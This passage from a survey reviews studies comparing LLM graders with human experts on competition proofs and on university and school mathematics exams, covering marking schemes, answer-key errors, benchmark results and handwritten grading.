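A marking scheme addresses differences in raters' standards. If it gives 2 points for a lemma and 1 for a partial proof of it, raters no longer have to decide what the lemma is worth. Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a detailed guide rather than a rigid checklist, so that an unexpected method could still earn full credit. Raters then have to use some judgment, which brings back some disagreement, but a strict checklist would give consistent marks that are unfair to original solutions.

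A marking scheme doesn't help a rater who overlooks an error in a proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* improved its guidelines after a pilot with four raters and about 300 proofs, and found that clearer instructions could not resolve most of the remaining disagreements, because they came from overlooked errors.

A second marker deals with that problem. Suppose each rater is wrong on 5% of proofs, independently of the other. They will disagree on about 9.5% of proofs, and if discussion always settles these correctly, the only mistakes left are the roughly 0.25% of proofs that both got wrong. In practice the improvement will be smaller, since some errors are hard for both raters to spot and some discussions end with the wrong verdict. Double marking also takes at least twice the work. *The Open Proof Corpus* used it for about a tenth of its proofs, so most of its labels come from a single rater.

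The last step is reconciliation, in which the raters agree on one grade. In TROJAN-Bench, the two experts reviewed their disagreements together and recorded a single grade for each solution. At the IMO, team leaders and coordinators negotiate for a similar purpose.

As with elegance, raters should record their own scores before any discussion, because agreement measured afterwards would be close to 100% and would mean very little. The QWK of 0.76 comes from the experts' independent scores, so it is a fair measure of how far they agreed.

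### When the answer key is wrong

Marking schemes and reference solutions can contain errors too. A small example is the rubric in *QEDBENCH* that wrongly excludes α = 1/2. Two raters who follow the same faulty scheme will make the same mistake, and agreement statistics will not reveal it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) found more serious errors. Its test has 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, contributed by specialists who had worked out the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have several of them wrong. The researchers went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. The corrected answer matched the model's in each case, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

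Two of the questions also did not specify all their conventions, so more than one answer could be right. Chandra and colleagues changed the answer key to allow for the conventions the models used.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a September 2026 check of older physics tests, including the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects. Of 98 apparent model errors on those questions, 86 were errors in the benchmark, 4 were the grader's and 8 were the model's. The published percentages are consistent with the researchers starting with 202 questions and removing the 86 faulty ones, leaving 116. After the removal, the share that one model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 55% to 83%. On another test, PRISM-Physics, 48 of 74 apparent errors were the grader's, 26 were the benchmark's and none were the model's.

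These tests compare final answers, but a marking scheme covers much more, including which steps are necessary and what each is worth. The experts who worked with Ma and colleagues were not satisfied with about 15% of the schemes. They could correct for a weak scheme while grading, but an LLM grader strictly instructed to follow it might not.

Errors in an answer key distort results more as solvers improve. If the key is wrong on five of 100 questions, those five account for a small share of the apparent errors of a solver that gets half the questions wrong, but they may account for most of the apparent errors of a solver that makes only two real mistakes.

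Rechecking only the answers that graders marked wrong can also make a solver look too good. If a specialist and a model make the same mistake, the model's answer matches the key and nobody rechecks it. Organisers should therefore recheck a random sample of the answers marked right as well.

### The ceiling for an LLM grader

An LLM grader could agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because the 90.4% agreement between experts reflects mistakes by both raters. If each rater is wrong 5% of the time, a flawless grader would agree with one rater's verdicts 95% of the time. *The Open Proof Corpus* uses agreement between experts as a point of comparison when it describes its best LLM graders as human-level.

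An LLM grader can score above 90.4% by being more accurate than the human raters. But if the 5% estimate is right, a grader that matched 98% of the verdicts would have to be repeating some of the raters' mistakes. The LLM graders in that study were also tested on a different set of proofs from the one used for the human figure. Their set had only 292 proofs, so chance could move a score of 90% by about 3 points in either direction, and a difference of a point or two between people and models means little.

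A similar calculation works for scores. The two experts for TROJAN-Bench had a root-mean-square difference (an average that gives large differences extra weight) of 1.09 points. If both are equally accurate and make independent errors, each is typically about 1.09/√2 = 0.77 points from the true score. A flawless grader would therefore differ from a single expert by about 0.77 points, and its correlation with that expert would be about √0.89 = 0.94. Its correlation with a grade that both experts settled on should be higher, because a good discussion removes some of their errors.

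These ceilings assume that every proof has a true score and that raters sometimes get it wrong. When raters apply different standards, no grader can match them all. In the study by Weber and Czocher, 62% of the mathematicians accepted the computer-assisted proof, so a grader that must give one verdict can agree with at most 62% of them. It could match a particular teacher's verdicts much more often, but only with information about what that teacher accepts as a proof.

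## How closely LLM graders match experts on competition proofs

LLM grading has been studied most on competition proofs, because experts have marked thousands of them and the 0–7 scale has a fairly settled meaning. Between June 2025 and October 2026, five studies compared LLM and expert grades on such proofs, but only for correctness and partial credit. None compared scores for readability, clarity or elegance, which Ma and colleagues say their grader doesn't assess.

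### Pass or fail

In 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* tested LLM graders on 292 proofs that human raters had marked as pass or fail. The raters had passed 36% of them, so a grader that failed every proof would have agreed with them 64% of the time.

| Grader | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
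| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 came close to the 90.4% agreement between human raters, while GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than a grader that fails every proof. Price was a poor predictor of accuracy. Grading the set cost about $118 with GPT-5 and $93 with o3, but under $4 with Qwen3-235B, which was almost as accurate as o3.

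Taking the majority of five verdicts usually added one to four percentage points. Voting removes mistakes a grader makes in some runs, but not those it makes every time.

Showing the graders a correct solution made little difference. It changed GPT-5's accuracy by −0.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's by −2.7 and o3's by +2.8, all of which could be due to chance. One fatal error is enough to fail a proof, and a grader can often find it without knowing another way to solve the problem.

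The graders were less consistent on 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, the undergraduate competition. OpenAI's o4-mini was 83.8% accurate on both sets, but GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 70.9%.

### What a marking scheme adds to a score out of 7

Scoring a proof from 0 to 7 is harder, because the grader must also decide how much credit an unfinished argument deserves. Ma and colleagues used the 435 expert-graded solutions in their dataset, ProofBench, to test what a grader needs to do this. Its 145 problems come from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one solution per problem.

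Six models then graded the solutions with different amounts of help. The table gives each one's mean absolute error (MAE) in points.

| Grader | Problem and solution only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
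| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme alone reduced the error by 0.6 to 1.5 points, and a reference solution alone reduced it by 0.1 to 0.6. The scheme contains information that a grader can't work out from the mathematics. In the USAMO problem about polynomials, for example, nothing in a solution shows that reducing the problem to a simpler case is worth exactly 1 point.

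Without the scheme or reference, o3 gave scores closer to the middle of the scale. It gave weak proofs (0 to 2 points from the experts) an average of 1.7 points too many, and strong proofs (5 to 7 points) 0.8 points less than it did with the scheme and reference.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the material it receives, but their figures support this only for GPT-4o, which did much worse than the other five models. With a marking scheme, those five were within 0.3 points of each other, and removing the scheme made each of them worse by at least twice that much. DeepSeek-R1 with a scheme was also more accurate than o3 without one. Someone choosing between buying a better model and writing a good scheme should probably write the scheme first.

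Adding a reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. The change raised each of the six graders' average scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points. With the scheme alone, o3 marked 0.38 points too low on average, so the increase brought its average bias almost to zero. Four of the other five graders were already too generous and became more so. Most of the changes in MAE are small compared with the margins of error, but GPT-4o's is not.

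The wording of the instructions mattered less. o3 graded best when allowed to credit valid alternatives to the scheme, with an error of 0.96 against 1.10 under strict instructions. Strict instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini less generous and lowered their errors by about 0.1 points.

### Repeated runs and extra steps

ProofGrader, the most accurate grader in the study, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and combines five runs. Its MAE is 0.926, compared with an average of 0.981 for a single run. The four extra runs therefore reduced the error by about 0.05 points, much less than the marking scheme did.

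Agreement with the expert also depends on how a program combines the five runs. The median score was within one point of the expert's for 77.7% of the solutions, compared with 75.5% for a typical single run and only 69.7% for the mean. A mean can be a fraction such as 3.2, which is more than one point from an expert's 2, whereas a whole-number score of 3 would be within one point. But the mean ranked solutions to the same problem better, because fractions break ties.

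Splitting the grading into steps had mixed results. When the models listed the errors in a proof and gave a pass or fail before choosing a score, o4-mini's grading error fell from 1.37 to 1.25, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Having o3 criticise its own grade reduced its grading error by about 0.05 points, and adding a final verdict after that did not reduce it further.

The error is likely to be somewhat larger than 0.926 in practice, for two reasons. First, Ma and colleagues chose the best set-up using the same solutions they used to measure its accuracy. Second, the LLM graders had the same marking schemes as the experts. When the researchers generated a new scheme for each problem, even with the same model and prompt, o3 agreed less with the experts.

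The researchers also read 50 solutions for which at least two of the five runs missed the expert's score by two points or more. Scores were too high about as often as they were too low. ProofGrader gave too much credit to solutions that followed the structure of the scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when a central claim was false. It gave too little when it deducted points twice for one flaw, penalised solutions for omitting trivial justifications, or penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof.

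### Choosing the best of several proofs

A grader that is about a point off can still pick the best proof from a batch well. In the experiment with 16 proofs per problem, the proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for those chosen by experts. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap between the other two. A pass-or-fail grader can't tell a proof worth 5 from one worth 7 if it passes both.

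Part of the gain came from the scheme, because o3 did significantly worse when it scored the proofs without it. ProofGrader also beat pairwise selection, whether o3 compared every pair of proofs or ran a knockout bracket.

*The Open Proof Corpus* found the opposite. Its researchers had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs for each problem. A random choice was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by verdict or by score raised this to about 36%, and choosing by pairwise comparison raised it to 47%. The results probably differ because the corpus has no marking schemes. Without a scheme, a grader has little basis for deciding what a score of 4 means, but it can still judge which of two proofs is better.

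### Partial credit

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) examined more closely what goes wrong without a scheme. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade two sets of AI-written solutions. The first contains 90 solutions by the same model to IMO shortlist problems. Human graders had scored these from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the scores to 1, 3, 5 and 7. The second set covers the 2025 IMO and USAMO and comes from MathArena, a website with human-graded AI solutions to recent competitions. Many of its 385 solutions had scored 0, so the researchers kept only about 14% of the zeros.

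When Gemini was given only the problem and the solution, its scores on the MathArena set had a correlation of 0.67 with the human scores. Its average error was 2.32 points, which is larger than the 1.87 points that would result from giving every solution the average human score. On the shortlist set, Gemini's average error was 1.76 points, compared with 1.68 for giving every solution the average.

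The correlation was high because Gemini was good at telling complete solutions from the rest, and most solutions in both sets were either complete or nearly worthless. It was much worse at grading incomplete solutions. It hardly ever gave less than 3 points, so its scores didn't reliably separate a solution with some progress from one with none.

The prompt may have caused some of this over-scoring. It describes 2 points as "minor progress", 3 as "partial progress" and 4 as "substantial progress". Olympiad markers seldom give more than 2 points for an unsolved problem, even when there is substantial progress, so a grader that applied these descriptions literally would give too many points.

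To improve the grades, Mahdavi and colleagues had the model write its own rubric before grading:

1. It sorts reference solutions from an online forum into groups with similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the solution it has to grade.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among those steps.
5. It looks for errors in the solution, including contradictions with the reference, and awards points using the rubric.

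Only the second and fifth steps depend on the solution being graded, so a program can store and reuse the results of the others. The researchers also tried two refinements. One gives more points to ideas that are harder to think of, and the other gives points for proving particular intermediate results, or milestones, by any method.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro's method | MathArena: MAE | MathArena: QWK | Shortlist: MAE | Shortlist: QWK |
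|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 2.32 | 0.36 | 1.76 | 0.43 |
| Similar reference solution added | 2.27 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.55 |
| Reference and basic rubric | 1.49 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| Rubric weighted by difficulty | 1.33 | 0.72 | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Rubric based on milestones | 1.26 | 0.73 | 1.20 | 0.71 |

On the MathArena set, the reference alone hardly reduced the error, while the rubric reduced it by another 0.8 points. This partly addresses the concern about ProofGrader, because Gemini wrote these rubrics from the reference solutions. A rubric can therefore help even when the grader doesn't have the experts' own scheme.

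Combining the two refinements gave worse results than using either one alone. Averaging repeated runs of the same method mostly didn't help, which suggests the improvement came from the rubric and not the extra computation. Different methods are less likely to make the same mistakes, and averaging four of them lowered the error to 1.11 points on the shortlist set.

### Ranking models and marking single proofs

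The highest agreement figures come from Luong and colleagues. Their grader, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. In 2025, they compared its grades with those of human experts for 14 public models on all 60 problems in IMO-ProofBench. The models' average scores from the grader and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

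These figures show how well the grader ranks models, and the models were easy to tell apart. On the basic problems, the average scores experts gave the models ranged from 12% to 89% of the available points. On the advanced problems, most models scored below 25% and the best scored 65.7%. A single outlier like this can raise a correlation considerably. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for 170 internal systems that Google DeepMind built while preparing for the 2025 IMO.

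Luong and colleagues also compared the human and LLM grades for each of the 840 solutions from the 14 models, using a confusion matrix, which counts how often each human grade occurs with each LLM grade. The most common disagreement was between "incorrect" (0 points) and "partial" (1 point). Such a mistake barely affects a model's average, because it changes the score by one point out of 7 on one of 30 problems. But it determines whether a contestant whose only progress is worth one point gets any credit.

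The researchers also used IMO-GradingBench to test graders on single proofs without a reference or guidelines. The set has 1,000 graded proofs, with about equal numbers in four categories, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. o3 did best, choosing the right category for 54.0% of the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 44.3%, with an average error of 30.2% of the scale, or about 2.1 points. Giving every proof a 3 would produce an average error of 2 to 3 points, depending on the exact scores within the middle categories.

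The same model can therefore rank solvers almost as experts do and still grade a single proof unreliably. Averaging smooths out errors in individual grades, and Luong and colleagues also point out that ProofAutoGrader has a reference and guidelines, which the graders in the other test lacked.

Two of their examples show what can still go wrong even with that help. In one, the task is to prove an inequality about the squares of positive numbers x, y, z and t that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The solver correctly noted that x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4), but then substituted the smaller quantity for the larger one in the condition and concluded that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt. This is false for x = 20 and y = z = t = 1, where the left side is about 16.9 and the right side is 20. ProofAutoGrader repeated the substitution without objecting, while the human expert gave the solution 0.

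In the other example, a solver found a new approach to a geometry problem but left a condition out of the main lemma. With the condition restored, the lemma is easy to prove and the rest of the argument works, so the human grader gave the solution 6 points. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the lemma was false as written. Given such cases, Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checks when individual grades matter.

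### Proofs with planted errors

The hardest of these tests is TROJAN-Bench, from October 2026. Its 48 solutions are based on correct USAMO proofs but contain planted errors, mostly logical gaps and misapplied theorems. As a result, they look much like correct proofs, and many deserve partial credit.

Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models, some both with and without a reasoning phase before the answer. The table shows QWK for seven of the models, averaged over single runs, and their MAE when they had help.

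| Grader | QWK with reference and scheme | QWK without either | MAE with reference and scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 0.37 | 1.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.10 |

None of the models reached the QWK of 0.76 between the two experts. Without a reference or scheme, the best result with any sampling method was 0.53. Reasoning helped a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 0.23 with reasoning turned off, even though it had the reference and scheme.

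GPT-4o, the model that scored the solutions in *MC-NEST*, barely agreed with the experts. Nearly all its errors were scores that were too high, and it gave 3.06 points too many on average. The *MC-NEST* solutions were different and mostly had correct answers, but this result is a good reason not to rely on GPT-4o's scores for rigour without a human check.

The reference solution and scheme helped 10 of the 14 model versions that Ospanov and colleagues tested with and without them, but made the other four worse. The researchers found that the smaller models they examined often couldn't follow the reference solution and made up details. The test's design may also contribute, since each flawed solution shares most of its text with a correct one, and a weak grader that looks for similarities will find many.

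GPT-5's error was 1.51 points on TROJAN-Bench, compared with 1.06 on ProofBench with the same kinds of help. Planted errors may be harder to find than solvers' own mistakes, so the ProofBench figure is probably the better guide to ordinary AI-written proofs. TROJAN-Bench covers only six problems, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Its newest models date from April 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger ones released since.

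### MABGrader: arguing for every possible grade

Ospanov and colleagues also propose MABGrader, named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics. In this problem, a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying each of several slot machines with unknown payouts and returning to the best one so far. MABGrader treats the eight possible grades as the machines.

The model first writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and states its confidence in each. In a separate role as judge, the same model then rates how fair one of these grades is, from 1 to 5, and a program converts the rating to a reward between 0 and 1. Every grade gets one rating. After that, the program always picks the grade with the highest value of

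average reward + c√(2 ln t / N),

where t is the number of the current round, N is how often the judge has already rated that grade, and c is a setting, here 0.25. The second term is larger for grades with few ratings, so the program keeps checking alternatives while spending most of its effort on the likely ones.

Suppose the judge always gives a 4 to the grade "5 points" (a reward of 0.75), a 3 to "2 points" (0.5) and lower ratings to everything else. After the first eight rounds, the values for these two grades are about 1.27 and 1.02, so the program picks "5 points" three times in a row. By round 12, the extra ratings have lowered that grade's value to 1.03, while the value for "2 points" has risen to 1.06, so the program checks "2 points" again.

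Ospanov and colleagues compared 16 rounds of this with the most common of 16 grades from the ProofGrader prompt. The table gives the QWK and the root-mean-square error (RMSE).

| Model | QWK, ProofGrader prompt | QWK, MABGrader | RMSE, ProofGrader prompt | RMSE, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | 2.14 | 2.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | 2.41 | 1.96 |
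| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 2.99 | 2.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 2.84 | 2.65 |

The paper reports a QWK 26.4% higher than ProofGrader's and 14% less error, figures that match the average of the four models' percentage improvements. The gains were large for Gemini and Qwen, but the best grader's QWK didn't change, so the method mainly brought weaker graders closer to the best one. It also made them less generous. Gemini's average bias fell from +1.33 to +0.34 points, probably because the model had to assess the case for a low grade before giving a high one.

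The comparison runs ProofGrader's prompt on models other than o3, so it doesn't show that MABGrader would beat the original ProofGrader, which uses o3. MABGrader also requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade new research.

### One model across the tests

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded single proofs in all five studies, and four of the studies report its mean absolute error (MAE) in points. The table lists these errors, with a range where a study tried several versions.

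| Solutions | Problem and solution only | With reference | With marking scheme or rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14–1.42 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 2.11 | – | – |
| MathArena, in Mahdavi and colleagues | 2.32 | 2.27 | 1.26–1.50 |
| IMO shortlist, in Mahdavi and colleagues | 1.76 | 1.58 | 1.19–1.36 |
| TROJAN-Bench | – | – | 1.50–1.61 |

The solutions, prompts and human graders all differed, yet the error was always about 2 points without help and between 1.1 and 1.6 with a scheme or rubric. The benefit of a scheme is therefore unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

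Errors of this size largely average out when researchers compare models over many problems, but not when a contestant has only six. Even with the best rubrics in *RefGrader*, the RMSE was about 1.8 points per solution. If the errors on different problems are independent and not biased in one direction, a contestant's total would typically be off by about 1.8 × √6 ≈ 4.4 points out of 42, more than half the value of a problem.

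## How closely LLM graders match teachers on school and university work

Students' solutions are usually shorter than competition proofs, but they are often messy or handwritten, and teachers mark them by the conventions of a particular course. LLM graders can be too harsh on this work, but they are more often too generous with proofs written by other models.

### Six graders on a discrete mathematics exam

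Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six LLM graders mark 28 students' answers to seven undergraduate exam questions, on topics such as proofs, probability and shortest paths. Each grader worked under two instructions. The strict one required explicit evidence and complete justification. After the first runs were too harsh, the researchers added a generous one that gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation.

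The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in points. Exact matches are for single questions under the generous instruction.

| Grader | MAE per question, strict | MAE per question, generous | Exact matches | MAE of exam total, strict | MAE of exam total, generous | Correlation of totals, strict / generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 22% | 15.96 | 11.25 | 0.46 / 0.45 |
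| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 22% | 12.66 | 8.00 | 0.58 / 0.34 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 17% | 14.70 | 11.79 | 0.38 / 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 15% | 12.46 | 8.16 | 0.01 / 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 17% | 16.29 | 11.14 | 0.48 / 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 20% | 18.39 | 13.75 | 0.46 / 0.44 |

The generous instruction reduced every grader's average error by 0.3 to 0.6 points per question, but the remaining errors were large. The paper doesn't give the maximum marks. However, it reports the error both in points and divided by the range of the human scores, so readers can calculate that range.

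| Question | Range of human scores | MAE of the six graders, generous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.91–1.29 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.80–2.73 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.88–2.34 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.38–3.14 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.18–2.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.25–1.84 |
| 7 | 10 | 1.86–2.93 |

The human exam totals covered a range of about 30 points. If they were evenly spread, giving every student the class average would produce an average error of about 7.5 points, slightly less than the best grader's 8.00. Gemini 3.5 Flash's error was close to the best grader's, but its totals had a correlation of only 0.20 with the human totals, so they were a poor guide to which students had done better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.34 under the generous instruction, but with only 28 students, the drop could be due to chance.

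Under the strict instruction, the errors mostly went in the same direction. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was off by 2.29 points per question, or about 16.0 over seven questions, and its totals were off by almost exactly that much. Under the generous instruction, more of the errors cancelled. Gemini 3.1 Pro's question errors added up to 13.2 points, but its totals were off by only 8.00. (The published figures are not fully consistent, since Claude Sonnet 4.6's strict totals were off by more than its seven question errors combined.)

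Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because the researchers used commercial chat interfaces and large files of answers. Gemini sometimes failed to find the file, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave acceptable output only after they split the data into three parts. A program that submits one answer at a time might get better results. The study also has only one set of human scores, so it can't show how often a second teacher would have disagreed with the first.

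### Teaching assistants in a proof course

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, compared human graders with each other. One graduate teaching assistant, one undergraduate teaching assistant and an LLM grader each marked the same 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question from a course on economics and computing. The LLM grader used three copies of o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that the course had chosen in spring 2025. Two copies graded independently and the third picked the better result.

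The course has separate rubrics for solution quality and writing quality, so this is a rare test of something close to clarity. The table shows how often two graders chose the same level.

| Graders | Solution, all parts | Solution, last part | Writing, all parts | Writing, last part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate | 87% | 93% | 95% | 93% |
| Graduate and LLM | 67% | 33% | 82% | 63% |
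| Undergraduate and LLM | 63% | 33% | 79% | 60% |

The LLM agreed with people more often about the writing than about the solution, but agreement is easy if most students write clearly enough for full marks. In the last part, the LLM agreed with people less often on both rubrics, while the two assistants still agreed with each other. One possible reason is that low opinions of the solutions also lowered the writing scores.

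The LLM's comments were more useful than its grades. Thirteen other assistants ranked anonymous comments on the same answers, along with the option of writing a new comment. When both human graders had left a comment, the LLM's came first in 28 of 81 rankings, the graduate assistant's in 25 and the undergraduate's in 15. But the LLM's comment also came last 23 times, and its average rank was slightly worse than the graduate assistant's (2.46 against 2.35). The assistants liked its detail when an answer had major errors and found it too long when the answer was largely correct. When neither human grader had commented, the assistants preferred to write their own comment in 60 of 112 cases.

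### Handwritten work

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 600 photographed handwritten solutions from two university courses, using the instructors' rubrics. Depending on the question, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the instructors on 89% to 99% of rubric items, GPT-5-mini on 89% to 98%, and GPT-5.1 on 87% to 95%.

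Levine and colleagues attribute 87% of Gemini's errors to misreading the page. That figure appears to be the average of the percentages for the five questions. Most of the errors came from two exam questions where misreading caused a smaller share of them, so counting every error equally gives about 75%. Misreading is the main problem either way, so better photographs may reduce errors more than better prompts would.

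Misreading made the graders too lenient in some cases and too harsh in others. Gemini wrongly gave credit about 2.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld it. When a photograph was blurred or rotated, it sometimes misread the work as containing a correct answer that the student hadn't written. The two GPT models made both kinds of mistake about equally often.

Yu, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to transcribe and grade calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, in spring 2025 (*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, 2026). Over 3,945 answers, its scores averaged 0.40 points lower than the teaching assistants'. On each quiz, between 68% and 86% of its scores were within one point of theirs, which is not a very demanding standard for short questions, some worth only 3 or 4 points. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 of its evaluations and judged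 79.8% fully correct, 10.7% incorrect and the rest acceptable.

GPT-5 was slightly too generous on a first-year exam at ETH Zurich. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, compared its scores with those of teaching assistants for 342 students. It gave an average of 7.89 points out of 20, against the assistants' 7.35. The line that best fits the data is

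GPT-5's score = 0.92 × assistants' score + 1.12.

The two scores are equal at 14 points, so GPT-5 tended to score weaker students higher than the assistants did and stronger students lower. The correlation was about 0.92, much higher than on the discrete mathematics exam, but many students had skipped some or all of these questions, and blank answers are easy to grade. Kortemeyer and colleagues considered the scores good enough for practice work but not for a high-stakes exam. When they accepted only the scores that passed a strict confidence test, about 70% of the items still needed a human grader.

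### Earlier results with GPT-4 and its successors

The first studies used models that are now well out of date. In Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Can we Use GPT-4 as a Mathematics Evaluator in Education?*, GPT-4 and three experts used the same rubric to mark 4,180 answers by 380 Korean sixth-graders. The researchers report high consistency in most cases. More detailed prompts improved the grading significantly, but standard techniques that make a model reason at length or vote among several attempts gave poor results when applied directly.

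GPT-4o, the grader in *MC-NEST*, did less well on university exams. In *Evaluating GPT-4 at Grading Handwritten Solutions in Math Exams*, Caraeni, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) had it mark 18 students' handwritten answers to five probability theory questions. The course graders had given an average of 89.9%.

| What GPT-4o saw | Average score | MAE, percentage points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's answer only | 97.6% | 9.4 | 0.28 |
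| With the correct answer | 85.0% | 9.9 | 0.55 |
| With the correct answer and rubric | 88.1% | 7.7 | 0.62 |

The MAE of 7.7 points is only 2.4 points lower than the error from giving every student full marks. GPT-4o was too generous without the correct answer. With the answer but no rubric, it was too harsh, because it rarely gave as much partial credit as people did. Even with both, it often gave full marks to faulty solutions of a problem on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its average. It often failed to find the wrong step in these fairly long arguments.

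Agreement is higher when the grader only has to check a final answer. In *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (2025), Bhandari and Pardos tested three OpenAI models on 18,000 worked solutions to college algebra questions. Language models had generated all the solutions to stand in for student work, and the graders compared each one with an answer key. GPT-4.1-mini matched the human labels 94.4% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 92.3% and GPT-4o 90.6%. Taking the majority result of ten runs raised agreement by at most 1.3 percentage points.

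Some results were much worse than these averages. On one question, people accepted 17% of the solutions and GPT-4o accepted 44%. It agreed with the human labels on 67% of the solutions, whereas rejecting every solution would have given 83% agreement.

The *µ-MATH* dataset, part of Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024), *U-MATH*, also tests the checking of final answers, on 1,084 model-written solutions to university problems. Its main measure is the F1 score. For the label "correct", precision P is the share of solutions marked correct that really are, and recall R is the share of correct solutions that the grader marks correct. Then

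F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best grader, had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 77.5%, so its F1 was 81.2%. The same calculation for the label "incorrect" gives 80.2%, and the average of the two is the reported score of 80.7%.

GPT-4o scored 77.4%. It rejected 30% of the correct solutions but accepted only 14% of the wrong ones. The dataset focuses on answers that are hard to check, often because the same expression can be written in several forms. LLM graders can therefore be harsh on model-written work too, at least when they have to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form.

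GPT-4 came closest to human levels of agreement on short school problems. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023), GPT-4 and three master's students labelled the steps in 116 model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or unnecessary. GPT-4, which could see the correct final answer, agreed with each student 86% or 87% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 88% to 91% of the time.

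The label "unnecessary" could measure efficiency, one part of optimality, but GPT-4 seems to have used it for only about 1.4% of steps in the full dataset. The overall agreement therefore gives almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 can recognise an unnecessary step.

### Why LLM graders can be too harsh on students

One cause is that LLM graders can apply a rubric too literally. The rubric for one question on the probability exam implied that students should refer to particular values in a payoff table. When students didn't, GPT-4o often deducted points, while the course graders did not. At Irvine, GPT-4.1-mini penalised valid methods that the rubric didn't list. Yu and colleagues reduced such errors by grading each answer with both a fixed and a more flexible rubric and keeping the higher score, which brought the grades closer to the assistants'.

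Reading answers literally can also make a grader too generous. The reviewers at Irvine found that GPT-4.1-mini gave too much credit to answers that followed the familiar steps but contained wrong reasoning.

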